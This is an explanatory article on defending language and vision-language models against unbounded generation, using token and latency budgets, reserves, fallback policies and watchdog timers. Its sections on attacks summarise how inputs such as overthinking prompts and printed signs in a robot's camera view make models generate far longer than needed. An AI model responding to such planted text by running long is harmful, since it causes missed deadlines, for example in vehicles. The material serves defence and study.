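# Token and latency budgets with fallback policies as a defence against unbounded generation

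## Why a model can generate without end, and what a budget does about it

A large language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and nothing in its design fixes the number of tokens in advance. Most answers stop at a length that suits the question. But some inputs, by accident or because an attacker chose them, make the model continue far beyond what the task needs, until a limit outside the model stops it. This is called unbounded generation. It wastes money when someone pays by the token, and it can make a correct answer arrive too late to be useful when a person or machine has to act by a deadline.

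One defence is to decide beforehand what limits to set and what happens when the model nears them. A token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may generate for one request or run. A latency budget is the longest the system may wait for something to act on. Stopping the model at either limit truncates its output, which can leave the system with half a paragraph of reasoning and no decision. The defence therefore also needs a fallback policy, which sets out what the system does instead when a budget is nearly used up. The fallback must finish in a time known in advance. For example, a delivery robot might stop and wait, or a chat service might pass the question to a smaller model with its own short limit. The system holds back part of the latency budget, called the reserve, so that the fallback has time to finish.

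A budget can be a hard or a soft limit. Code outside the model that cuts off generation is a hard limit, which the model cannot exceed. An instruction to be brief, or training that favours short answers, is a soft limit, which lowers the usual length but does not guarantee a maximum.

### Where the length of an answer comes from

A model handles a request in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt, including any image. All of this input is available at once, so the hardware can work on many tokens in parallel. In the decoding phase, the model generates the answer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model ordinarily has to make a full pass for each one.

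On each pass, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding software picks one. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the text as complete. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) states that generation ends only when this token appears or the output reaches a maximum length. Because the model predicts the end-of-sequence token like any other, an input that keeps that token's probability low will keep the model running.

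If prefill takes time *P*, each generated token takes time *t*, and the answer has *N* tokens, the request takes roughly *P* + *N* × *t*. At 50 tokens a second, for example, the model generates 40 tokens in less than a second and 4,000 in 80 seconds. The formula is approximate because *t* is not quite constant. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on running time, points out that each step takes somewhat longer as the text grows, because the model has to consult more stored material from earlier tokens. Han and colleagues nevertheless find that time is approximately proportional to output length under fixed settings, and their measurements lie close to a straight line.

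Reasoning models make *N* much larger. Before answering, such a model generates a reasoning trace, the tokens in which it works on the problem, and the trace can be many times longer than the answer. Users often never see the trace, but they still have to wait for it. An attacker can induce an overlong trace on demand, but one can also occur without an attacker. *Do Not Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, makes this point in its title, and researchers now call long traces on simple questions "overthinking".

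### Attacks on running time

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues studied how an attacker could make a neural network use more energy and time, whereas earlier research on hostile inputs had mostly studied how to make a network give wrong answers. They called their inputs sponge examples because the inputs soak up energy and time. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the attack is based on the observation that two inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of both. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) puts the increase in energy and latency at roughly 30 times on language models whose internals the attackers could inspect. In a separate test on a commercial translation service whose internals they could not inspect, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds (six, according to Gu and colleagues).

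Sponge examples worked partly by exploiting the hardware. Some processors save work by skipping zeros in a network's internal values, and sponge inputs leave fewer zeros to skip. Later attacks on text generators concentrated on length. NMTSloth, an attack on machine translation systems, delayed the end-of-sequence token until the output reached its preset limit, and raised processing time on ordinary processors by 85% to 3,153%. NMTSloth also reports that 1,370 of 1,455 publicly available translation models had a maximum output length of between 500 and 600 tokens, which it describes as far above typical outputs. Almost all of these models therefore had a limit that still left an attacker plenty of room to lengthen the output.

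Engorgio applied the approach to open-source large language models. With full access to a model's weights, it made outputs about 2 to 13 times longer than usual, typically filling more than 90% of the permitted length. LoopLLM also reports filling over 90% of the limit, by driving the model into repetition, but it reports only about 20% for earlier methods that merely delay the end token. That lower figure is hard to reconcile with Engorgio's result unless the models or the limits differed. The two papers are therefore better evidence that an attack can run a model to its limit than of how the methods rank.

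Reasoning models then gave attackers a way to force even longer outputs. OverThink, published by Kumar and colleagues in 2025, targets applications that draw on outside documents. It lengthens the model's hidden reasoning, with a token overhead of up to 46 times, while the answer stays correct. ThinkTrap, from late 2025, works against commercial services without access to the model's internals and produced 50 to 100 times the tokens of a standard request. ReasoningBomb produced outputs averaging 18,759 tokens, about 6 to 7 times the length of responses to harmless queries. It also reports a ratio of 286.7, but this compares the output with the attacker's own short prompt, so Gu and colleagues, whose survey is the source of all these figures on text generators, do not count it as an amplification factor.

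An amplification factor is the cost or time under attack divided by the cost or time on an ordinary input. The survey recommends using the median over a set of harmless inputs as the denominator, with the same model, settings and hardware as the attack, because a single badly chosen baseline can produce almost any ratio. It also points out that when an attack runs the model to its configured limit, the factor is mostly that limit divided by the normal length. The operator therefore limits the strength of the attack by choosing the limit. If an ordinary answer takes 100 tokens, the attack can reach a factor of 40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but no more than 4 with a limit of 400.

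An output-lengthening attack differs from the familiar denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with more traffic than it can handle. A flood exhausts network resources such as bandwidth, connections and sockets, and operators respond by limiting the rate of requests, filtering malformed ones and buying spare capacity. An output-lengthening attack can consist of one well-formed request of ordinary size, which passes the rate limits and filters and then uses far more processor time than its length would suggest. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on algorithms, such as a text pattern that makes a search routine take its slowest possible path. Because the excess work happens inside the model's computation, the defence has to limit how much work any one request can cause.

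The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of software risks that many development teams work from. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the tenth entry in its 2025 list for applications built on language models, covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. One harm it lists is "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up bills that a provider cannot sustain. Much of its advice, such as input size checks, rate limits, user quotas and restrictions on queued actions, suits a flood of requests. It also recommends timeouts and throttling for resource-intensive operations, which are closer to a latency budget, and graceful degradation, which keeps a system partly working under heavy load and resembles a fallback policy. It does not recommend a cap on output tokens.

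In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition, which it presents as drawing on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the guide. Three-quarters of the ranking still rests on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on incident records, so the rise reflects growing concern more than a count of attacks. The entry now calls for token-aware cost controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers on agents, systems that let a model take many steps and call tools. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another vendor, attributes the change to reasoning models, which raise the cost of each request, so that limits on the number or size of requests no longer suffice by themselves. These additions mainly limit spending, and an answer can arrive a minute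 too late without breaching a daily spending cap.

### Readable text in a robot's view

A minute's delay is itself a problem for a robot. In July 2026, Han and colleagues reported how a robot's response time changes when someone places readable text in view of its camera. The robots they considered use a vision-language model, which is a language model joined to an image encoder, to decide what to do from a camera image. Such a model can read text in the scene and may respond to it as though it were part of the task. The attacker controls only the text and its placement. They have no access to the model, the developer's instructions or the generation settings, and can observe only the robot's outward behaviour, including how long it takes to respond.

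The researchers tested three models, Kimi-VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma3, on 3,000 road scenes from a public driving dataset, none of which they had used when choosing their texts. The developer's instruction asked for a driving decision in one sentence. For every scene, they timed the model on the clean image and on the same image with one of four texts inserted. They ran each case three times, took the median to reduce timing noise, and divided the attacked time by the clean time. The test took 216,000 runs in total.

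All four texts slowed all three models on average. The mean slowdown ranged from 1.15 times, for the weakest text on Kimi-VL, to 6.96 times, for the strongest on Gemma3. The Gemma3 result is less representative because the researchers had used that model to select the texts, and they treat the result as an upper reference. An attacker who does not know which model a robot runs should expect a slowdown nearer to those on the other two models, which were 1.15 to 2.24 times on Kimi-VL and 1.81 to 3.11 times on Qwen3-VL.

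In a smaller comparison on 100 images, a long passage of unrelated text left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times the clean figure, so extra text alone does not explain the slowdown. Prompts from ThinkTrap had almost no effect when placed in an image. Prompts from OverThink had little effect on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL but slowed Gemma3 by 2.4 to 3.8 times. Attacks on text models therefore do not automatically work through a camera. One of the study's own texts slowed Gemma3 by 16.75 times on these 100 images, well above any mean in the full test. The larger test gives a better general estimate, but the gap shows how strongly the result depends on the scene.

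The effect also occurred with a real camera. With a printed sign in front of a small robotic vehicle in an office, response times rose by 4.74 times on Kimi-VL, 2.06 times on Qwen3-VL and 2.03 times on Gemma3. The test used one static indoor arrangement with three repetitions, so it shows that the attack is physically possible but is too limited to estimate its strength on a street.

For a system with a deadline, the slowest cases matter more than the mean. In the road-scene test, the added delay at the 95th percentile, which only one attacked case in twenty exceeded, was 29.5 seconds for Kimi-VL, 36.7 seconds for Gemma3 and 69.5 seconds for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL did not have the highest mean slowdown ratio, so an operator who looked only at averages would have misjudged which model was the most dangerous. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 410 metres in 29.5 seconds, and it is hard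 to think of a driving decision that could wait that long. Han and colleagues timed the models on data-centre processors, and no vehicle drove on the answers, so the results measure delay and are not direct evidence about accidents.

A maximum token limit was already in force throughout. It was one of the fixed settings that the attacker could not change, and during the search for effective texts, at least one text made the reference model generate up to that limit. Han and colleagues do not state the limit's value, but it was high enough for a one-sentence decision to take over a minute longer than normal. The limit guaranteed that generation would eventually stop, which protects a server from an endless request, but it did not keep the response time short enough because nobody had based it on when the vehicle would need its answer.

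### The defence that the study proposes

Han and colleagues recommend setting explicit time and token budgets and switching to what they call a bounded policy as the model approaches either limit. Under this policy, the system might return a structured partial answer, end generation early, or fall back to a smaller model that produces only the decision the robot needs. They note that this would occasionally sacrifice a helpful explanation. They also suggest a lightweight monitor that checks the first part of the output for signs of a long run and enforces a hard timeout, since slow cases can often be recognized early.

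For implementation, they point to existing work on models that alternate between short and long reasoning, and on training models to adapt their output length to the problem. Both could make ordinary operation faster, but neither guarantees a limit on length, because a model trained to be brief on ordinary inputs may still run long on an input chosen to cause this. Trained brevity is therefore a soft limit and needs a hard limit as a backstop.

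The case for enforcing a budget rather than trying to recognise each attack is still fairly strong. Gu and colleagues note that several attacks on reasoning models preserve the quality of the answer and often escape detection, which gives a filter little evidence to act on. A hard limit does not have to identify the cause of a long output, so it applies equally whether the cause is a hostile sign or a harmless but confusing street scene. The fallback belongs in the defence from the start because, according to the survey, whether a slowdown becomes a failure depends on the amplification factor, the spare time before the deadline, the limits already in place and what the system does with a late result.

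Han and colleagues tested the attack but not the countermeasures, which they only discuss at the end of the paper. They propose no budget, measure no switching time and compare no fallbacks. We hardly need an experiment to show that outside code can stop generation. We do need experiments to learn how low the limit can go before it cuts off answers the robot needs, and whether a robot is any safer if an attacker with a printed sign can trigger its fallback at will.

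## Setting the time limit and turning it into a token budget

How low a limit can go depends first on how long the system can wait, which depends on the task. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when its camera captures an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop. That leaves 24 metres before the brakes must engage, so the deadline *D* is 1.7 seconds after the camera captured the image. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same obstacle leaves 4.1 seconds. Gu and colleagues point out that the standard levels of driving automation do not define a single deadline, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and the vehicle's control policy.

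The clock starts when the camera captures the image, before the model receives its prompt. The deadline has to cover image processing, any wait behind other requests, the model's work and the command to the brakes, so an operator who times only the model will set the token budget too high. *BAR Conjecture* (2025), a paper on trade-offs in language-model services, likewise measures the inference budget in end-to-end wall-clock time, including the time to retrieve outside documents and call tools.

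The consequences of a late answer depend on whether the system waits for the model before acting. Fan, Zou and Ma (2025) mention two driving systems that illustrate this in their paper on *TimeBill*, a system for running language models within a time limit. DriveGPT4 generates driving decisions from what it perceives. If a car waits for such a decision before it acts, the model is inside the control loop and a late answer can mean a collision. Autoware.Flex translates instructions in ordinary language into a form that driving software can use. If that software keeps steering and braking in the meantime, the model only advises, and a late translation is mostly an inconvenience. Fan and colleagues count any run that exceeds its time budget as a system failure, which suits a model inside the control loop. For a model that only advises, a sensible deadline is when its advice would be out of date.

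### When a slowdown becomes a missed deadline

A slower model does not always make the system late. Let *T* be the normal time from input to action, and let one stage, such as the language model, take a share *f* of it. The other stages take (1 − *f*)*T*. If an attack slows the one stage by a factor *A*, the total time becomes

(1 − *f*)*T* + *fAT* = *T*[1 + *f*(*A* − 1)].

The system misses its deadline only if this total exceeds *D*. Solving for *A* gives the condition that Gu and colleagues state:

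*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

Suppose a system normally takes 200 milliseconds to answer, has a deadline of 400, and spends half its normal time in the language model. The right-hand side is 1 + (2 − 1)/0.5 = 3. At a threefold slowdown, the model takes 300 milliseconds instead of 100, the other stages still take 100, and the answer arrives exactly at the deadline. Any greater slowdown makes it late. If the model took only 5% of the normal time, an attacker would have to slow it by a factor of more than 21 to cause a miss.

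*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that slowed one stage of a pipeline far more than the whole. The target was the camera software of self-driving cars, which detects objects in each frame and then tracks them between frames. The altered images made the detector report objects that were not there. Trackers keep a lost object in memory for some frames in case it reappears, so the false objects accumulated and the tracker had to make more and more comparisons. Across four such systems, two video datasets and three graphics processors, the attack added an average of 453.8 times the normal tracking time, but only 28.4 times the normal time for the whole pipeline. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger gives an *f* of about 6%, though this is a ratio of averages. The individual results imply shares from under 2% to 44%, depending mainly on the tracker and the dataset.

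An increase of 28.4 times is still very large when the normal time is short. On one of the processors, with a common tracker called SORT, the SlowTrack attack raised the total delay to 1,082 milliseconds from a calculated normal time of about 21. Tracking made up about 23% of that normal time. An attacker would need to make tracking about 18 times slower to miss a 100-millisecond deadline, and SlowTrack made it more than 220 times slower.

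Ma and colleagues also injected modelled delays into Baidu's Apollo driving system in a simulator. The car crashed in 95% of runs under SlowTrack, in about 30% under two earlier attacks on the detection stage alone, and in none without an attack. The crash rates do not closely follow the measured delays. One of the earlier attacks delayed the BoT-SORT tracker by about 2.5 seconds and gave crash rates of 40% and 50% in the two traffic scenarios. SlowTrack delayed ByteTrack by only about 0.6 seconds and gave crash rates of 80% and 90%. With ten runs per setting, an operator could not use these results to set a safe deadline and would still have to derive one from the vehicle's speed and surroundings.

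Amplification can also be large but harmless if the total time stays within the limit. Gu and colleagues describe Groundswell, an attack that floods an object detector with false candidates. Its most aggressive version raised the detector's total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, past the 30-millisecond limit that the attack's creators adopted. A stealthier version produced about 13,000 candidates where an ordinary image produced 101, but the total time reached only 24 milliseconds, so the system stayed on schedule.

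The condition assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them, but neither is guaranteed. In a pipeline of several models, an attacker may be able to choose which path a request takes. Gu and colleagues cite AESOP, which increased computation 2,407 times by targeting a path through the pipeline, compared with 117 times by targeting the most vulnerable single model. An operator should therefore work out the condition for every path a request can take.

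For a language model, the token limit puts a ceiling on *A*, so the operator can work back from the deadline to a token limit. The model may take at most *D* − (1 − *f*)*T*, which is what remains of the deadline after the other stages have taken their normal time. In the 400-millisecond example, that is 300 milliseconds. The operator then calculates how many tokens fit into that time.

### From seconds to tokens

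Response time grows almost in a straight line with output length, so the operator can convert one to the other with

time = *a* + *b* × tokens.

Here *a* is the time taken by prefill and any other fixed overhead, and *b* is the time to generate each token. The operator estimates both by timing replies of different lengths and fitting a line to the results.

Han and colleagues give four timings for one road image with different texts inserted: 8.2 seconds for a reply of 115 tokens, 12.4 for 177, 26.8 for 392 and 47.7 for 714. A line through the shortest and longest replies has *a* = 0.62 seconds and *b* = 0.066 seconds per token, or about 15 tokens a second. It is within 0.35 seconds of the other two timings. For 32 tokens, the line gives 2.7 seconds, which agrees with a separate measurement in the study of about 2.5 to 3 seconds for the first 32 tokens of slow replies.

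With a deadline of 10 seconds and nothing else using that time, the token budget is (10 − 0.62)/0.066, or 142 tokens. If the operator reserves 2 seconds for a fallback, the budget falls to (8 − 0.62)/0.066, or 111 tokens. That limit would have cut off the model's 115-token reply to harmless, unrelated text in the scene, even though the developer's instruction asked for a decision in one sentence.

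No token budget fixes this, because the model is too slow for the task. In the braking example, a deadline of 1.7 seconds leaves room for 16 tokens with no reserve. A control loop that runs ten times a second has 100 milliseconds per cycle, and the fixed overhead of 0.62 seconds exceeds that before the model generates a token. The timings come from data-centre processors, so a vehicle's own computer might well be slower. The developer can shorten the required answer to a code of one or two tokens, or use a smaller or faster model. Otherwise, the developer has to move the model out of the fast loop and use its output as advice to a simpler controller that never waits for it.

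Because part of the response time is fixed, time can also grow by a smaller factor than tokens. In the printed-sign test, Qwen3-VL generated 2.71 times as many tokens but took only 2.06 times as long. If the rest of the response time stayed the same, the formula for one slowed stage gives *f* = (2.06 − 1)/(2.71 − 1), or about 62%. The same calculation gives 97% for Kimi-VL and 95% for Gemma3. These are rough figures from three repetitions, but they show why an operator needs both *a* and *b*, since a token count alone would have overstated the delay on Qwen3-VL.

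### How much time to hold in reserve

If *R* is the reserve, the time held back for the fallback, and *O* is the time that the other stages need, the token budget is

(*D* − *O* − *R* − *a*)/*b*, rounded down.

The reserve has to cover the time needed to notice that the limit is near, stop the model, run the fallback and pass on its result. Stopping takes a little time because code outside the model normally acts between tokens, so it has to wait for the current step to finish. At the speed in the driving example, each second of reserve reduces the model's token budget by about 15 tokens.

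The fallback largely determines how big the reserve must be. A command to stop and wait might take 50 milliseconds, which reduces the large model's budget by less than one token. A small model that starts in 0.2 seconds, generates a token every 10 milliseconds and has a limit of 30 tokens would need 0.5 seconds, which reduces the budget by about eight tokens. These figures are illustrative, so the operator should measure the real ones under the worst conditions the fallback might face. If the small model shares a processor with the large one, whatever slowed the large model may slow the small one too, and a reserve measured on an idle machine will then be too short.

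If *D* − *O* − *R* − *a* is zero or negative, there is no time to call the model and still fall back safely, so the system should not call it for this decision.

### Why the time per token varies

The straight line holds for one set of conditions, so *a* and *b* will drift after an operator measures them. Fan and colleagues derive part of this variation from the structure of the model. In the prefill phase, the model compares the prompt's tokens with one another, so the computation contains a term that grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of *n* tokens, they estimate the time as *c*₂*n*² + *c*₁*n* + *c*₀, where the coefficients depend on the model and the machine. *a* is therefore constant only for prompts of a given length. An attacker who can lengthen the prompt, for example through a long document that the system retrieves, can use up the time limit before the model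 produces the first token of the answer, so a token budget for the output also needs a size limit on the input.

In the decoding phase, the time for a step depends on how many earlier tokens are stored in the key-value (KV) cache. Fan and colleagues estimate this time as *pk* + *q*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the cache, *p* is the time each one adds, and *q* is a constant. Because *k* grows with each step, *b* is an average over the answer. An operator who fits the line to short answers will therefore underestimate the time for long ones, which are what an attack produces.

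The coefficients also depend on the machine. On three graphics processors, the same SlowTrack attack with the SORT tracker produced delays of 847, 1,082 and 1,018 milliseconds. Even on one processor, timings vary with memory access, temperature and whatever else is running. Servers also usually process requests in batches, which raises total output but can make each step slower for an individual request. A budget measured under light load may therefore fail when the server is busy.

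For these reasons, the mean is the wrong value for *b*. If run times are spread roughly evenly around it, about half the runs that reach the token limit will take longer than planned. A better method is to generate replies of exactly the budgeted length under the heaviest load the system will accept, and use a high percentile of their times. If the 99th percentile in the driving example were 0.1 seconds per token, the 8 seconds left after the reserve would allow 73 tokens instead of 111.

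The right percentile depends on how often the system makes decisions. A chat service might accept one late answer in a hundred, but at that rate a robot that decides ten times a second would miss a deadline every ten seconds on average. The misses would probably come in clusters, because a heavy load lasts for a while. Gu and colleagues recommend that evaluations report the longest run of consecutive misses as well as the miss rate.

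When a single miss could be catastrophic, engineers look for a proven bound, called the worst-case execution time. This requires an analysis that covers every input, schedule and hardware state within its stated assumptions. Gu and colleagues warn that the slowest run in a test is not such a bound, even if an attacker produced it, and that a bound based on ordinary inputs is unsafe once an attacker can influence the running time. Graphics processors make the analysis especially difficult because their caches, changing clock speeds and competing tasks affect the timing. A hard token limit simplifies the analysis by capping the length of the answer, but the analysis must still bound the time of each step. Fan and colleagues fit their coefficients to measured times and suggest least squares as one method. A least-squares line runs through the middle of the measurements, so an operator who wants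 a bound has to add a margin above it.

### Fixed and percentile budgets

The simplest budget is the same token limit for every request. NMTSloth found that most public translation models set this limit between 500 and 600 tokens. Such a narrow range suggests that developers kept a customary setting instead of choosing one based on their own traffic or deadlines. At the speed in the driving example, a 500-token limit would allow a reply that takes more than 33 seconds.

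A fixed limit works better when the operator calculates it from the deadline. It applies to every request, and an attacker cannot change it by changing the input. But an easy question that normally takes 50 tokens gets the same limit as a hard one, so an attack on easy questions can still waste most of the budget.

A percentile budget follows ordinary use more closely. The operator records the lengths of ordinary answers and sets the limit so that, say, 99% of them fall under it. TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack that Gu developed with other colleagues, applies this idea to object tracking by limiting how many objects enter each of three matching steps, using the 99th percentile of the counts in ordinary video. These limits alone reduced tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. With further measures that restrict and remove suspicious tracks, tracking time fell to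 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. The attack in the test was not adapted to the defence, so an attacker who knew the limits might do better.

A budget set at the 99th percentile of ordinary answer lengths cuts off 1% of ordinary answers. For a service with 100,000 requests a day, that is 1,000 truncated answers, and the harm depends on what those answers were for. The percentile also doesn't account for the deadline, so the operator should use whichever limit is smaller. If 99% of ordinary answers stay under 300 tokens but the deadline allows only 111, the budget must be 111. When the deadline allows far fewer tokens than the percentile, it is a sign that the model is too slow for the job.

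An attacker can also raise the percentile of recorded lengths if the operator keeps updating it from live traffic. If slightly more than 1% of requests are attacks that run to the current maximum, the 99th percentile becomes that maximum, and the budget no longer restricts anything. The sample has to come from trusted traffic, and the operator should review it before raising the limit.

Old limits distort the record of answer lengths because they cut off the longest answers. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats these answers as censored, meaning that their recorded length is only a lower bound. In one of the paper's examples, a model attempted the same mathematics problem three times. It finished correctly after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and incorrectly after 3,032 in another, and in the remaining attempt it was still working when it reached the 4,096-token limit,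 so the full length of that answer is unknown. If 30 of 1,000 ordinary answers reach such a limit and a program records each as 4,096 tokens, it will report the old limit as the 99th percentile, when the true value is higher and unknown. If the operator leaves the 30 answers out, the estimate will be too low. Survival statistics can combine records made under different limits, but if every request had the same limit, the only direct remedy is to run a sample again with a higher one.

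Jiang and colleagues also show why length alone is a poor basis for a budget. At any limit, each answer is correct, incorrect or unfinished. The chance of success is the chance that the model finishes in time multiplied by its accuracy on the answers it finishes. If 60% of answers finish within 1,000 tokens and 90% of those are correct, the system succeeds 54% of the time, but checking only the finished answers would give 90%. Accuracy on finished answers can also rise or fall misleadingly as the limit changes, because the model finishes a different set of questions under each limit.

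Their method, CRATER, estimates these probabilities for a new question at every budget up to the old limit. It models the rates at which a running answer finishes correctly or incorrectly, both of which depend on the question and the model. The researchers used the predictions to choose a model and a budget before generation began. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the mean cost by 53.39% compared with a strong reference, while correct completions fell from 97.30% to 96.42%. The savings depend on hypothetical token prices, and the method measures tokens rather than seconds. For a system with a deadline, CRATER is mainly useful to estimate how much the chance of success falls when the operator lowers the limit.

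### Predicting the length of an answer

If the system could predict the length of an answer, it could set a budget for each request. Earlier predictors, which Fan and colleagues review, sorted requests into five or ten length classes or asked the model itself to estimate the length of its answer. Those classes are too broad to be of much use in meeting a deadline. If ten equal classes covered answers of up to 2,000 tokens, each would span 200 tokens, or about 13 seconds at the speed in the driving example.

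TimeBill uses narrower classes. A small language model predicts a range for the response length from the prompt, and the system uses the top of that range, capped at the operator's maximum. Fan and colleagues trained this predictor on the lengths of the target model's own responses, because models differ in how long their answers to the same prompt are. The system converts the predicted length to time with the prefill and decoding formulas and compares the result with the time budget.

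When the estimated time exceeds the budget, TimeBill discards part of the prompt's cache after the prefill phase, so that each decoding step has less to process. Discarding more saves more time but can make the answer worse, so the system chooses the proportion separately for each request. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.066 seconds per token is constant and the prompt's cache accounts for the other 0.016. Discarding half the cache would reduce the time per token to 0.058 seconds, and 127 tokens would then fit in the budget instead of 111. Discarding the whole cache would still leave the constant 0.05 seconds per token, so the method cannot bring a very long answer within a short budget.

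Fan and colleagues report that TimeBill raised the share of tasks completed and maintained response quality under several rules for handling overruns. But the completion rate is an average over the test prompts, and an attacker picks prompts on which the predictor is wrong. If the predictor estimates 100 tokens and the model generates 700, discarding the cache will not be enough to meet the deadline, so the system still needs a hard limit.

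Predicting the output length can even make the worst case take longer. *Predict-then-Diffuse* (2026) applies length prediction to diffusion language models, which refine all the positions of an answer together rather than one after another. Such a model needs a length before it starts, and a long one wastes computation on short answers. The system predicts a length from the prompt and runs the model at about that length. If the output has no end token, which is rare, it runs the model again at the maximum length. This is reasonable for reducing average computation, but the slowest request has to wait for both runs, which takes longer than using the maximum from the start. An operator with a deadline would have to include both runs in the latency budget or replace the second with something shorter.

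### Budgets that follow the difficulty of the question

An adaptive budget is based on an estimate of how many tokens a question is worth, rather than how many the model will generate. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Brown, Muppidi and Shahout, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates each question's difficulty or best reasoning length before the full generation begins. One version of the predictor uses the model's internal values, and another uses only the text of the question. An allocator then divides a fixed total of tokens among a batch of questions, giving more to those where the predicted gain in accuracy is greatest. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this improved accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points over equal budgets with the same total number of tokens. It closed more than half the gap between equal budgets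 and an ideal allocation based on what each question actually needed.

Gu and colleagues prefer budgets that adapt to difficulty over a single fixed limit, because a fixed limit can truncate hard but legitimate reasoning. They also caution that the robustness of adaptive methods against attackers is largely untested. Such methods are vulnerable because they predict difficulty from an input that the attacker may have written. Han and colleagues found that the texts that slowed their models made the task appear to need more reasoning, which is much the same signal that a difficulty predictor uses. If the predictor rates a hostile question as hard, the system will give the attacker a larger budget.

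With a shared total, that mistake takes tokens from other users. Suppose ten questions share 4,000 tokens, or 400 each if divided equally. If a hostile question appears hard enough to receive 2,200, the other nine get 200 each, and some of their answers may no longer fit. The total cost has not risen, so an operator who watches only spending would not notice.

The operator can limit the damage by capping the estimated budget at a ceiling based on the deadline. A hostile input can then get at most the full ceiling, as it could under a fixed budget. An easy question still gets a smaller budget, which saves money and leaves more time for a fallback. A separate maximum on each request's share protects the other questions in a batch. The system also needs a minimum budget, because a predictor that misclassifies a hard question as easy will cut off an answer that could have finished before the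 deadline.

A developer can also tell the model its budget and let it plan its own answer. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested this on a fixed set of 1,000 problems, stating the time limit in words and using tokens as a stand-in for time. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model trained under an 8,000-token limit answered 78.6% of the problems correctly, but only 28.4% both correctly and within the budget. A model trained under a 16,000-token limit answered 78.2% correctly, but only 3.7% both correctly and within the budget. The training limit seems to have affected answer length much more than the request in the prompt did.

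Training can make a model respond better to the time it has left. *Timely Machine* (2026) gave models three-quarters of their usual time. Qwen3-8B could not adapt and failed to finish its reasoning within the limit. TimelyLM-8B, trained to check a timing tool and adjust its reasoning to the remaining time, finished more tasks. On easier mathematics problems, most of the answers it finished on time were correct. On harder mathematics and science questions, it finished more often but was not clearly better than the other models, presumably because those questions needed the reasoning it had left out.

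## Enforcing the limit while the model generates

Telling a model its budget does not make it stop there, so the operator needs code outside the model to enforce the limit. This code fits naturally in the decoding loop, the part of the serving software that requests tokens from the model one at a time. There it can count each token and check the time before requesting the next one.

### A loop with two limits

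The pseudocode below enforces a token budget and a latency budget together.

```
function answer(prompt, t0):
    cutoff = t0 + D - L - R
    if clock() + prefill_time(prompt) >= cutoff:
        return fallback(nothing, "no time to start")
    state = prefill(prompt)
    output = empty list
    repeat:
        if length(output) >= N:
            return fallback(output, "token limit")
        if clock() + step_time >= cutoff:
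            return fallback(output, "time limit")
        token = next_token(state)
        if token is the end-of-sequence token:
            return output
        add token to output
```

*t0* is the moment the deadline starts to run, *N* is the token budget, and *D* and *R* are again the deadline and the reserve. *L* is the time later stages need, for example to send a command to the brakes. The operator sets prefill_time and step_time to cautious estimates, such as the 99th percentile under heavy load.

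After each token, the loop checks whether the model has generated the end-of-sequence token and, if so, stops and returns the answer. If not, but either limit is near, it switches to the fallback and passes on the reason, because the rest of the system has to treat a truncated answer differently from a finished one. Otherwise, it generates the next token.

The clock used to enforce the time limit should be monotonic, meaning it only moves forward. Software sometimes corrects a computer's ordinary date-and-time clock, and a correction that moved it back two seconds during generation would delay the cutoff by two seconds. Monotonic clocks on different machines start from different points, so a program that passes a request to another machine should send the time remaining instead of a clock reading.

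In the driving example, with a deadline of 10 seconds and a reserve of 2, the token budget was 111. Under normal conditions, the model reaches 111 tokens after 7.95 seconds, so the token limit and the time limit take effect at almost the same moment. When conditions change, they stop the model at different points. If the machine slows to 0.1 seconds per token, 111 tokens take 11.7 seconds and the answer misses the deadline, whereas the time limit stops the model after 73 tokens. If the request first waits in a queue for 5 seconds, a token limit alone lets the model run until 12.95 seconds. The time limit stops it after 36 tokens, but only because its clock started at *t0* and so includes the wait.

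### What each limit misses

A token limit caps the number of decoding steps, but not the wait before the first step or the time each step takes. An attacker can therefore slow the server without lengthening anyone's answer. Gu and colleagues list an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which strains a server's scheduler and its memory for stored tokens. It increased the wait for the first token by a factor of 20 to 280. Other users' answers could have arrived late even with a limit of ten tokens each.

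A clock alone has the opposite weakness, because the point where it truncates an answer depends on load. The same question might get 111 tokens on a quiet night and 36 at a busy hour, so a developer investigating a bad answer may not be able to reproduce it. Someone who loads the server can also shorten other people's answers. A clock also does not control cost on a fast machine. At 200 tokens a second, the 7.38 seconds available for decoding would allow 1,476 tokens, about thirteen times the budget.

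Neither check can run while the model is computing a step. If a long prompt takes 12 seconds to prefill, the loop will detect the overrun only after those 12 seconds, unless its estimate was good enough to prevent the call. If the model crashes, the loop may never reach the next check. A robot therefore needs a separate timer, often called a watchdog, which starts the fallback at the cutoff whether or not the loop has responded. The timer should run in a different process, preferably on the controller that steers and brakes. Gu and colleagues describe a simpler guard of this kind in Ultralytics, a widely used object-detection package, which abandons the remaining images in a batch once a time limit has passed. They point out that this turns an overrun into missing or partial results.

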